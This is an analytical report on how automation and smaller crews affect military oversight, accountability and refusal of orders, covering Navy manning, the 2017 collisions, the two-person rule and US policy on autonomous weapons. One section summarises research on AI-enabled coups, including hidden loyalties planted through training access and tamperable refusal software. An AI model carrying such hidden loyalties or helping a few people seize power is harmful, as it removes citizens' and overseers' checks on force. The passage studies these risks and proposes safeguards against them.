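*Navy Force Structure* (2017), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Navy began cutting crews on its surface ships in 2001 under a policy called "optimal manning". The Navy wanted to work more efficiently and save on personnel. In an early experiment, ships completed long deployments, some of them in combat, with roughly 20 to 25 per cent fewer people. Teams ashore took over some of their maintenance and paperwork, and the Navy waived some standard procedures. By 2010, however, the Navy had concluded that the wider policy was harming its ships' readiness, and it began to restore the crews.

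The savings were small compared with the rise in maintenance costs. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), GAO testimony to the Senate, compared costs at the start of the policy with those in 2015. Annual personnel costs had fallen by $0.6 million per destroyer and $14.6 million per aircraft carrier, after inflation. Annual maintenance costs had risen by $9.3 million per destroyer and $41 million per carrier.

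Pendleton told the senators that smaller crews had let the ships deteriorate, and that this had contributed to costs greater than the savings. The audit behind his testimony supports a weaker conclusion, because Navy officials also blamed longer deployments and other factors, and GAO did not separate their effects. For most types of ship, costs and backlogs also kept growing after the policy ended. That could mean something else was driving them, or that years of neglected maintenance took a long time to put right.

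The Navy also designed two new types of ship for small crews. Both ended up with more people than it had planned.

| Ship | Early plan | Later crew |
|---|---|---|
| Littoral Combat Ship, core crew only | 40 | 50 |
| Zumwalt-class destroyer | At most 95 (1996 goal) | Up to 175 (2015), then 197 (2023) |

The Navy planned to staff the Littoral Combat Ship, which works in shallow coastal waters, with a core crew plus 15 to 20 sailors to run whichever set of equipment it was carrying, such as mine-hunting gear. A frigate, by comparison, had about 170 people. Contractors would do most of the Littoral Combat Ship's preventive maintenance, flying out to it if necessary.

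GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014) examines the ship class's first overseas deployment, a ten-month deployment in 2013 during which USS Freedom was based in Singapore. The Navy had added ten sailors to the core crew beforehand and soon made the increase permanent. Even so, the crew averaged about six hours' sleep a day against a Navy standard of eight, no better than earlier studies had found with a core crew of 40. They slept even less when major equipment such as the diesel generators broke down. Engineers aboard said the ship would not have got under way without the contractors who travelled with it.

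The core crew also borrowed engineers who had come to run the small boats in the ship's surface-warfare equipment. The anti-submarine equipment has no such boats, so it comes without these engineers. Freedom's crew therefore had spare capacity partly because of its surface-warfare mission, and its engineers did not know how they would cope on a different one.

Some of the planned labour savings depended on automation, but an official quoted in MarineLink's *Fatigue Afflicts US Navy LCS Crews* said that not all of Freedom's automation had worked as the designers expected, and that the Navy had fixed some of the problems in later ships. By then, adding people was difficult. GAO found that a core crew of more than 50 would require major changes to the ship's sleeping quarters. GAO also estimated that the ship cost about as much per year as larger ships with bigger crews, or perhaps more, although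 the Defense Department questioned whether the figures were comparable.

In 2016 the Navy abandoned the Littoral Combat Ship's original crewing scheme and gave each ship a single mission and a significantly larger crew, according to *Overhaul of Littoral Combat Ship Program Likely to Increase Risks and Costs* by POGO, a campaign group critical of the ship. The Navy continued to rely on contractors, however. Defense News (2021) reported a GAO finding that they still travelled overseas to do even routine and minor maintenance. A small crew that depends on contractors is resilient only if they can reach it, which would be much harder in a war.

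In a 1996 memo, *SC-21 Manpower Goals*, Murphy, the admiral in charge of surface warfare, set a crew limit of 95, including the helicopter detachment, for the programme that led to the Zumwalt. He insisted that the reduction must not harm safety, health or retention. By January 2015 the figure had risen to 175, again including the helicopter crew. Defense Daily's *Navy Manning Up the DDG-1000 Zumwalt* attributes the most recent part of that rise to the needs of the propulsion plant and the computer networks. The U.S. Navy's *Destroyers (DDG 1000)* (2023) gives a standard crew of 197, which it still describes as "optimal manning".

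The 1996 goal was for an early concept, so the Navy did not simply misjudge a finished design by half. Automation also seems to have saved some labour, since an ordinary destroyer, though smaller, had a crew of about 250 in 2014. But the Navy needed some of the extra sailors to look after the complicated machinery and networks that were supposed to make a small crew possible. An army that replaces console operators with software may also need more technicians. In GAO's *The Size and Composition of Navy Ship Crews* (2017), an interview about the audit, Pendleton said that crews tend to grow as the Navy learns more about a new ship.

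### Overwork and the collisions of 2017

In the summer of 2017 the destroyers USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain, both based in Japan, collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. The Navy already had evidence that its crews were overworked. It set crew sizes by assuming that each sailor at sea would do 70 hours of productive work a week and be on duty for a total of 81. Pendleton told the Senate that a 2014 Navy study had found sailors working 90 hours a week and on duty for 108. That leaves less than nine hours a day for sleep, meals and everything else. The Navy also left work in port out of its calculations, even though the sailors who stayed aboard had to cover for those who were away.

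The Navy found that overwork, fatigue and poor training had contributed to the collisions, according to GAO. The Washington Times (2021) cites a National Transportation Safety Board finding that sailors on watch on both bridges had slept little or not at all the night before, which impaired their awareness of the situation and their ability to react.

The 17 deaths should still not be attributed to optimal manning, which the Navy had started to reverse seven years earlier. Fewer ships were meeting a roughly constant demand for deployments, and the Navy scheduled no training time for its cruisers and destroyers based in Japan. By June 2017, 37 per cent of those crews' warfare certifications had expired. Sailors in larger crews might have slept longer, but they would still have needed time to train.

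The Navy has since recalculated how many people it needs. It revised its standard working week in January 2019 and later raised the required crew of its main class of destroyer by 32, or about 10 per cent. It has found it harder to fill the posts. Navy Times (2021) reported that, by the Navy's own count, the shortage of sailors on surface ships grew from 8 per cent in October 2016 to 15 per cent in September 2020. The true gap was larger, because the Navy had compared its crews with the number of posts it could afford, not the number it needed according to its studies.

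Military Times (2023) quotes the surface fleet's command as saying that ships had 14 more sailors on average than in the summer of 2017. Yet in November 2023 the Navy had 70,705 enlisted sailors available for its carriers, surface ships and submarines, 13,674 (about 16 per cent) fewer than it needed, according to GAO figures in The Columbian. A ship can gain sailors and still fall further short if the Navy raises its estimate of the number required.

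These totals are approximate because GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024) found the Navy's data on crew numbers and skills insufficiently reliable. In a survey GAO published in September 2024, 63 per cent of the ships' executive officers who responded said that a lack of sailors made it moderately to extremely difficult to make repairs while under way. Sailors told GAO that a submarine might borrow 10 to 12 people from other vessels for a deployment, leaving "a huge vacuum" behind. Borrowing can hide a shortage on the deploying vessel without adding anyone to the fleet.

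### Doing the work by hand

The McCain had enough people on its bridge. According to the Navy's investigation, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the ship's speed at the same time, and told another sailor to take over the speed. The sailors accidentally transferred the steering to the second console as well. The helmsman believed the steering had failed, and the crew took about three minutes to regain control, too late to avoid the tanker. Several of the sailors on watch had come temporarily from a cruiser with a different steering system and had not had enough training on the McCain's.

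The US Army's air-defence manual also recommends splitting a job when the pace quickens, but an extra person can make matters worse if the crew has not practised the handover. The danger is greater in a crew that relies on AI, because its members may have to take back work they seldom do. If two people supervise software that does the work of a dozen, as the executive Wald imagined, a software failure leaves those two with a dozen people's work. Commanders can authorise a crew that has lost its network links to decide for itself, but the crew will still have the same number of people to do the work.

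War games have tested part of this problem. In the Pacific game that Wilcox and Metcalf describe, the organisers discouraged the team from using AI at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. Once the players could use AI, they still adopted its flawed plan. In the exercise about a Chinese cyber-attack, by contrast, the students settled on a far less aggressive policy than the software first recommended. People can evidently overrule such a system when they have formed their own view.

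In separate experiments with staff officers at the Army's headquarters for North America, language models could not reliably calculate, reason about geography or remember earlier work. These were 2025 models, and some of their weaknesses have probably faded since. But a jammed link can cut a team off from even a good model. As Wilcox and Metcalf describe them, neither game removed the software halfway through to test whether the team could finish without it.

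Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem before consulting AI, and that instructors "break" the models in training so that officers see how they fail. This would help staffs notice bad output. A crew also needs regular practice with the software switched off so that it can cope with no output at all, and this takes up some of the time the software was meant to save. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, warns that too much automation will erode a staff's critical thinking. Canter is writing about Pentagon offices, where an officer whose critical thinking has weakened can usually take another day over a paper, but an air-defence crew doesn't have that extra time.

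### Where future commanders learn

Removing junior posts saves money immediately, but the harm to officers' judgement may take ten years to appear. Officers learn judgement largely by doing small jobs under supervision. A lieutenant who compiles a running estimate learns which reports tend to be wrong and hears a superior criticise the estimate in detail. Richards and Arrington want a smaller staff with more expertise per officer, but they would automate some of the work through which officers acquire that expertise.

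Smaller crews also leave fewer experienced officers to promote. Suppose an army needs ten new battalion air-battle directors a year. If it has fifty lieutenants who have served in control stations, it can take the best fifth. If automation cuts that number to fifteen, the army has to take two out of every three, including some it would once have rejected. It could recruit from other branches, but those officers would have spent even less time seeing how the system makes mistakes.

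The Navy ran into a version of this problem on the Littoral Combat Ship. Officials told GAO that the Navy had added three ensigns, its most junior officers, to each of USS Freedom's crews and planned to put four in every crew, partly to build up a group of officers who knew the new type of ship. A ship designed for the fewest possible people has few bunks for those who are there mainly to learn, and a command shelter with two seats would have the same lack of space.

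Moving sailors up to fill gaps does not solve the problem. Task & Purpose quotes a complaint to GAO that junior personnel were "gaining senior status and not knowing what they are doing". This shows that a service can fill a senior post with someone who is not ready for it. However, it is one group's account of a fleet short of both people and time, so it does not show what automation would do.

Simulators could replace some of the lost experience. A lieutenant might fight more mass attacks in a week of simulation than in a career at a real console, and software could vary the attacks so that officers didn't just memorise a drill. But they would practise only the failures that the simulator's designers had thought of, and they would never have to persuade a tired sergeant or a sceptical colonel. An army could also keep a third seat in the control station for a junior officer in training.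 Staffing reviewers would see the seat as waste, but the junior officer could help cover if one of the other two people fell ill.

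## Who can refuse an order and who answers for it

A junior officer in a third seat could also object to an order. It usually takes several people to carry out an order to fire, and any of them can refuse, ask for confirmation, or report it afterwards. In a Patriot battery, for example, if the target might be an airliner, the soldier who presses "engage" can wait a few seconds before doing so, which may give someone time to check the screen again.

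In Patriot's automatic mode, hesitation lets the shot go ahead, so a soldier with doubts has to act on them at once.

### What a refusal can stop

American military law protects refusal only in clear cases. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, soldiers must presume that an order is lawful and disobey at their own risk, unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. An order to shoot prisoners is patently illegal, but an order to strike a building that a database lists as a naval headquarters is not, even if the building has since become a school. Refusal therefore protects better against a criminal commander than against a mistaken one. Questions and delay help more with mistakes, but a crew with two minutes to act has little time to question or delay an order.

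Cutting a crew reduces the number of people who might refuse. Suppose each person would refuse a particular unlawful order with a probability of 5 per cent, whatever the others did. The chance that at least one of n people refuses is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each person independently had a 5 per cent chance of refusing an order, the chance of at least one refusal would be 46 per cent among the dozen people in the executive Wald's description of fire control, but about 10 per cent with the "two men in a can" who would replace them.

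The 5 per cent figure is invented, and people do not decide independently. One refusal can encourage others, but silence can also spread, as it did on the Vincennes when nobody followed up one officer's doubts. People also need to know what they are contributing to before they can refuse. An analyst who updates a database entry in January has no order to refuse when a general uses it in March, so a large organisation may have far fewer potential objectors than staff.

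A commander can also replace someone who refuses. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him, and the 38th went into the city under another commander. A court martial later sent Xu to prison.

Some of the most useful objections to a strike concern policy rather than law. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that under British targeting doctrine a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law, and a policy adviser considers the question "should we?" A lawful strike can anger a country whose support is needed for a peace settlement, split a coalition, or lead local people to stop supplying an army with intelligence. No fixed rule settles such matters, so software that checked only for legality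 would allow these strikes. Summers accepts that Western forces cannot keep their present model of oversight and also choose targets at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements people should continue to make.

A headquarters trying to cut posts might give both questions to one adviser, leaving one fewer person whose job is to object. Even if it keeps both advisers, a commander can overrule or ignore them. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) refers to reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike.

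### Two keys and one president

The United States has a two-person rule for nuclear weapons, which requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is with a weapon or its critical components. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or forbidden.

Two officers share each underground control centre for the Minuteman, America's land-based nuclear missile. Both check a launch message against sealed codes, and they must then turn their launch switches at the same time. The switches are too far apart for one person to turn them all. A launch also normally needs a matching command from a second crew in another control centre, so two officers who conspired could not easily start a war. The arrangement guards against theft, sabotage, honest mistakes and a single officer who has become irrational.

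The US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. The president may consult the defence secretary and the generals but does not need their agreement, or that of Congress. Officers at the Pentagon confirm the president's identity with a code and send the order on to the crews. At each stage, two people check that the order is genuine. This does not restrain the president, because nobody is responsible for deciding whether the order is sensible.

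In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to join a Minuteman crew, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

A senior officer could still refuse an illegal order. General John Hyten, who then led US Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would tell a president if an order was illegal, and that the two of them would look for a lawful alternative. Such a refusal would be a real obstacle, but it would depend on one general's nerve during a very short conversation, and the president could dismiss him.

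An army could copy the two-person rule in its targeting cells by requiring two officers to approve each strike. This would double the work of approval and use up some of the labour that AI had saved. The second approval would add little if both officers relied on the same screen, or if the second officer only confirmed that the first had authority. To check a commander's judgement, the second officer needs a separate source of information and the right to refuse.

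### Could a few people seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) extends the argument about refusal from single strikes to the control of a state. The report comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. It notes that nobody has been able to seize a country alone. Plotters need soldiers to turn out and officials to keep the government running, and they must worry that too many will refuse. If AI could do this work, and a few people controlled the AI, those few would no longer need anyone else's consent.

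They describe several ways control could become this narrow. A head of state or a company's chief executive could have AI systems built to be loyal to them personally, instead of to the law or the institution. Someone with access to a model's training could plant a loyalty that later users would not detect. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, persuade and break into computer networks far better than its opponents.

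The proposed safeguards are meant to restore some of the old obstacles. Developers and governments would use model specifications and contracts to require that AI follow the law and not help with a coup. Independent groups would test whether models obeyed these rules, and auditors would search the models, training data and code for hidden loyalties. Security measures would have to withstand even the developer's senior executives. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, and no single person would direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

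That last limit is a rule against centralisation, based on Davidson and colleagues' worry about a commander who copes very well with the work. Critics of small crews usually oppose centralisation because they fear that one commander will be unable to cope.

The argument depends on AI that can replace large numbers of soldiers, including those who would guard buildings, arrest opponents and patrol streets. Present plans for air defence fall far short of this. A general who controlled every Patriot battery in the country from one console still could not use them to occupy a parliament. Smaller crews matter mainly as a precedent, because an army that gets used to removing people from one task may consider less often what those people could have prevented.

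Refusal by soldiers has sometimes been decisive. In August 1991, officers of a Soviet special forces unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. But soldiers often obey, which arguably makes them a weak safeguard. Many coups have succeeded because troops followed their officers, and the 38th Group Army entered Beijing without Xu. Soldiers' ability to refuse can still be worth keeping, especially if plotters cannot tell beforehand whether troops will obey.

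Another reply is that engineers can build software to refuse unlawful orders. Such software might do better than people in some respects, because it has no family or career to protect and every copy would refuse the same order. Davidson and colleagues themselves rely on such software when they ask for AI that follows the law.

If software is meant to refuse illegal orders, whoever can alter it can alter every copy at once. A general with access to the settings might need only one engineer, instead of having to persuade, threaten or replace a thousand reluctant soldiers, some of whom would reveal the plan. Legality is also hard to judge from inside an operation. People who seize power usually claim a legal basis, such as an emergency decree, and the software would have to decide whether the decree was valid. Armies have a legitimate reason to want an override, because a program that refused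 too readily in an air-defence battery could leave the crew undefended, but someone plotting to seize power could use the same override.

The US government has already resisted some limits set by suppliers. In February 2026, according to Just Security, Anthropic objected when the Pentagon rejected safeguards the company had proposed for its contract. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and signed a contract with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, explains that the Pentagon's January strategy calls for models free of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. This leaves room for software that refuses unlawful uses, but the Pentagon would decide what was lawful and could replace a supplier that disagreed about as easily as General Xu was replaced.

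### The reasonable commander

The law of war requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. Trabucco and Larsen (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* that a test of reasonableness applies to all of these duties. When a strike kills the wrong people, a court considers what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, as well as whether the commander was wrong.

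The standard goes back to Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops devastated northern Norway as they retreated in 1944. The Soviet pursuit he feared did not come, but an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on the charge over this destruction because it could have seemed necessary to him when he ordered it. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a similar test to Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. It asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected.

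AI changes what a commander can be expected to know. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026) gives the example of an enemy launcher 50 kilometres away that has just fired. A rocket fired in response takes about a minute to reach the launcher, which leaves at best another minute or two to validate the detection, clear the airspace, approve the strike and send the order before the launcher moves. The radar locates the firing point but doesn't show what surrounds it or whether the launcher is still there.

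Suppose the launcher had parked beside a clinic. A commander with only the radar report could argue that nothing had indicated a clinic, but one whose software combines that report with satellite images might have had a picture of the clinic somewhere on the network. According to the Lieber Institute article, such systems reduce the uncertainty that has historically justified commanders in accepting more risk. They also encourage armies to act faster, so a commander might be held to a higher standard with less time to meet it. Much would depend on whether a court considered an image "available" to someone who had ten seconds to find it.

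Trabucco and Larsen stress that a commander using a decision-support system, often with the help of a targeting board, still evaluates the information and authorises the attack. They recommend telling Danish commanders how a system was trained and tested and what its risks are, so that they can meet the standard. Having this information also affects how their decisions are judged, because relying on a tool that often misses tanks in snow may be reasonable for an officer who has never heard of the problem, but not for one who has.

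Some responsibility could also arise earlier, when an army adopts the software. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. States have not agreed whether this covers decision-support systems. Trabucco and Larsen discuss legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska's argument for reviewing systems that could undermine compliance with the law, shape military decisions, supply intelligence that commanders act on, and contribute to harm. They reply that testing during ordinary procurement can address many of her concerns.

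Either kind of review could miss the effect of a smaller crew. If reviewers approve a system with six people at the consoles and the army later cuts the crew to two, most of the people who could have refused an order are gone, even though the software hasn't changed.

### Answering for other people's crimes

Command responsibility is a separate doctrine, under which a superior can be guilty because of what subordinates did. A prosecutor has to show that the superior had effective control over them, knew or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish those crimes. The standard case is a general who hears that a unit is killing prisoners and does nothing.

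The doctrine is hard to apply to software because a program cannot commit a crime. If a program labels a bus as a missile launcher and a lieutenant approves the strike in good faith, the general may have no subordinate's crime to answer for. Prosecutors could instead examine the general's own conduct, such as sending the system into a city after reading that it confused buses with launchers. The state remains responsible for unlawful acts by its forces even if no individual is guilty. Just Security concludes that existing law still holds people and states responsible, but that bad data, operator error and poor oversight can combine to make it hard to say who was at fault.

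Militaries also hold commanders professionally answerable, whether or not anyone has committed a crime. The Navy removed the captain of the USS Fitzgerald from command after the ship's 2017 collision, even though he was in his cabin when it happened.

### Blame and control

Supporters of a single named commander can point to this tradition. A commander who knows they will answer for a strike has a strong reason to insist on good intelligence, enough staff and working software. When thousands of people contribute to a target list, each can say that the mistake happened somewhere else. After the Minab strike, reporters could not find out who had approved the target. Having fewer people involved and a complete log would at least show who approved a strike.

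But the person named may have been unable to prevent the mistake. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to absorb the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, despite having had perhaps very little control over it, and the system's reputation survives. The senior commander in the invented raid, who had 7.5 seconds for each track, would be an obvious candidate for this kind of blame.

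Both arguments can be right about the same strike. Whether the officer named in the log could have done better depends on the time available, what the screen showed, the consequences of refusing, and whether the officer could have asked for a second person or a slower pace. If someone else had set the crew size, the thresholds and the default, punishing the officer would leave those causes in place for the next crew.

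An army could keep responsibility clear by naming the people who plan a control centre as well as the commander who runs it. The official who cuts the centre from ten people to three could sign a statement that three can supervise it, up to a given number of tracks. Whoever sets the referral thresholds could sign for those. After a mistaken strike during a raid of 60 tracks, investigators would know whether the crew had misused a sound system or had faced twice the load that the planners had considered safe. Few planners would welcome this, since the risk of blame now falls mostly on whoever is at the console.

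### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last reissued in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase is deliberately flexible because the Pentagon believes the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive does not require a person to approve every shot.

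The directive has more specific requirements for design and training. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls. An autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within the period and area the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or seek further input from an operator. This last requirement is a referral rule in the sense used here, though the directive does not specify how many operators must be free to respond.

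Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The directive exempts certain weapons that an operator supervises, including those that defend staffed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption covers much of air and missile defence, where planners most want to reduce crews, and it does not depend on how many people supervise the weapon.

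The directive therefore sets no minimum crew, no minimum decision time and no maximum number of weapons per operator. It arguably implies a limit, because it defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A weapon whose crew was too small to do this in a heavy attack would not meet the definition. But applying that reading would require someone to measure when a crew becomes too small.

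The 2023 version appears to have remained in force in late 2026. In July, Tan (2026) was still calling for an update in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, because no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In mid-September, Oliverio described the 2023 text as the current rule.

The directive also covers only weapons, so it does not govern a decision-support system such as Maven. Broader Pentagon strategy documents do apply to such systems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, these documents emphasise that AI should support personnel instead of replacing them and that military leaders remain responsible for decisions. They do not specify how many people should assist those leaders.

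### Bills in Congress and talks at the UN

US senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and members of the House of Representatives introduced a seventh in July. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the House bill in *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The table lists the provisions most relevant to supervision.

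| Bill | Sponsors | Relevant provision |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons, Reed | Sorts AI uses by how much human judgement they need to reduce risks to life |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | Requires a clear chain of command, and operators who can shut a system down and assess whether its output is lawful |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans some uses, and requires evidence that AI used for force makes no more errors than trained operators |
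| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Sends uncertain or unusual outputs to a person for further review |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Requires training and design that help people understand the situation in which a weapon operates |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly, Cotton | Requires a study of when AI improves or weakens the performance of the people who use it |
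| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs | Would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" over lethal force into law |

Just Security analysed the Senate bills and found that they do not specify how much time, information and independence an operator needs. It also asks whether people who must quickly validate hundreds of recommendations can exercise independent judgement at all. Gillibrand's bill would give referral rules a legal basis, but more referrals without more reviewers would only lengthen the queue. The House bill would make it harder for a future defence secretary to drop the directive's central phrase, but would not make that phrase any less vague.

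Kelly and Cotton's proposal comes closest to addressing crew size, because it would require the Pentagon to identify the jobs in which AI affects people most and the conditions under which AI harms their performance. A good study of this kind could supply the numbers that the other bills lack. Just Security expected the annual defence policy bill to include some measures on military AI.

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Drafts that government experts debated in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and proposed limits on an autonomous weapon's targets and on the duration, area and scale of its use. Limiting scale and duration would reduce what one person has to oversee, but the drafts set no ratio of people to weapons and no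 minimum time for a decision. A General Assembly resolution of December 2024 on military AI in general set neither.

### An approval button and seven empty posts

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group of House members that holds hearings but cannot pass laws, heard five witnesses at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The hearing record includes an August New York Times article about a drone, guided entirely by AI, that killed three Ukrainians. Nobody at a console could have refused the final decision to strike, so questions about responsibility would have to start with whoever built the drone and whoever launched it.

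Most of the concern, however, was about systems in which a person still gives approval. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Anna Mysyshyn, the Ukrainian researcher, told the commission. According to Oliverio, Mysyshyn doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it caused harm. She added that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software.

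Mysyshyn was giving an expert opinion and did not measure how often this happens, but her point about evidence is sound. When officials answer criticism of military AI by promising that a human will always decide, they are describing a step in a procedure. Whether that step gives anyone control depends on details the promise leaves out, such as how many other systems the same person is watching.

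The Pentagon has few people to examine those details. GAO found that the department's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council that was supposed to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said this was because the division had other priorities. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staffing shortage and give the council a formal charter.

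The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and the division has three members. The ratio of 126 uses per member overstates the problem because the military services and defence agencies do much of the work of putting the rules into practice. The division does not approve strikes, and its vacancies are not evidence that any particular crew is too small. But someone has to assess whether two operators can supervise what twelve used to do, preferably someone with no stake in finding that they can.

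The division also has mixed duties. Officials told GAO that its task was to speed up AI adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, while removing regulatory barriers. Until August 2025 its parent office, CDAO, reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. CDAO now reports to the head of research and engineering, so a warning from the division has to pass through one more official before it reaches the deputy secretary.
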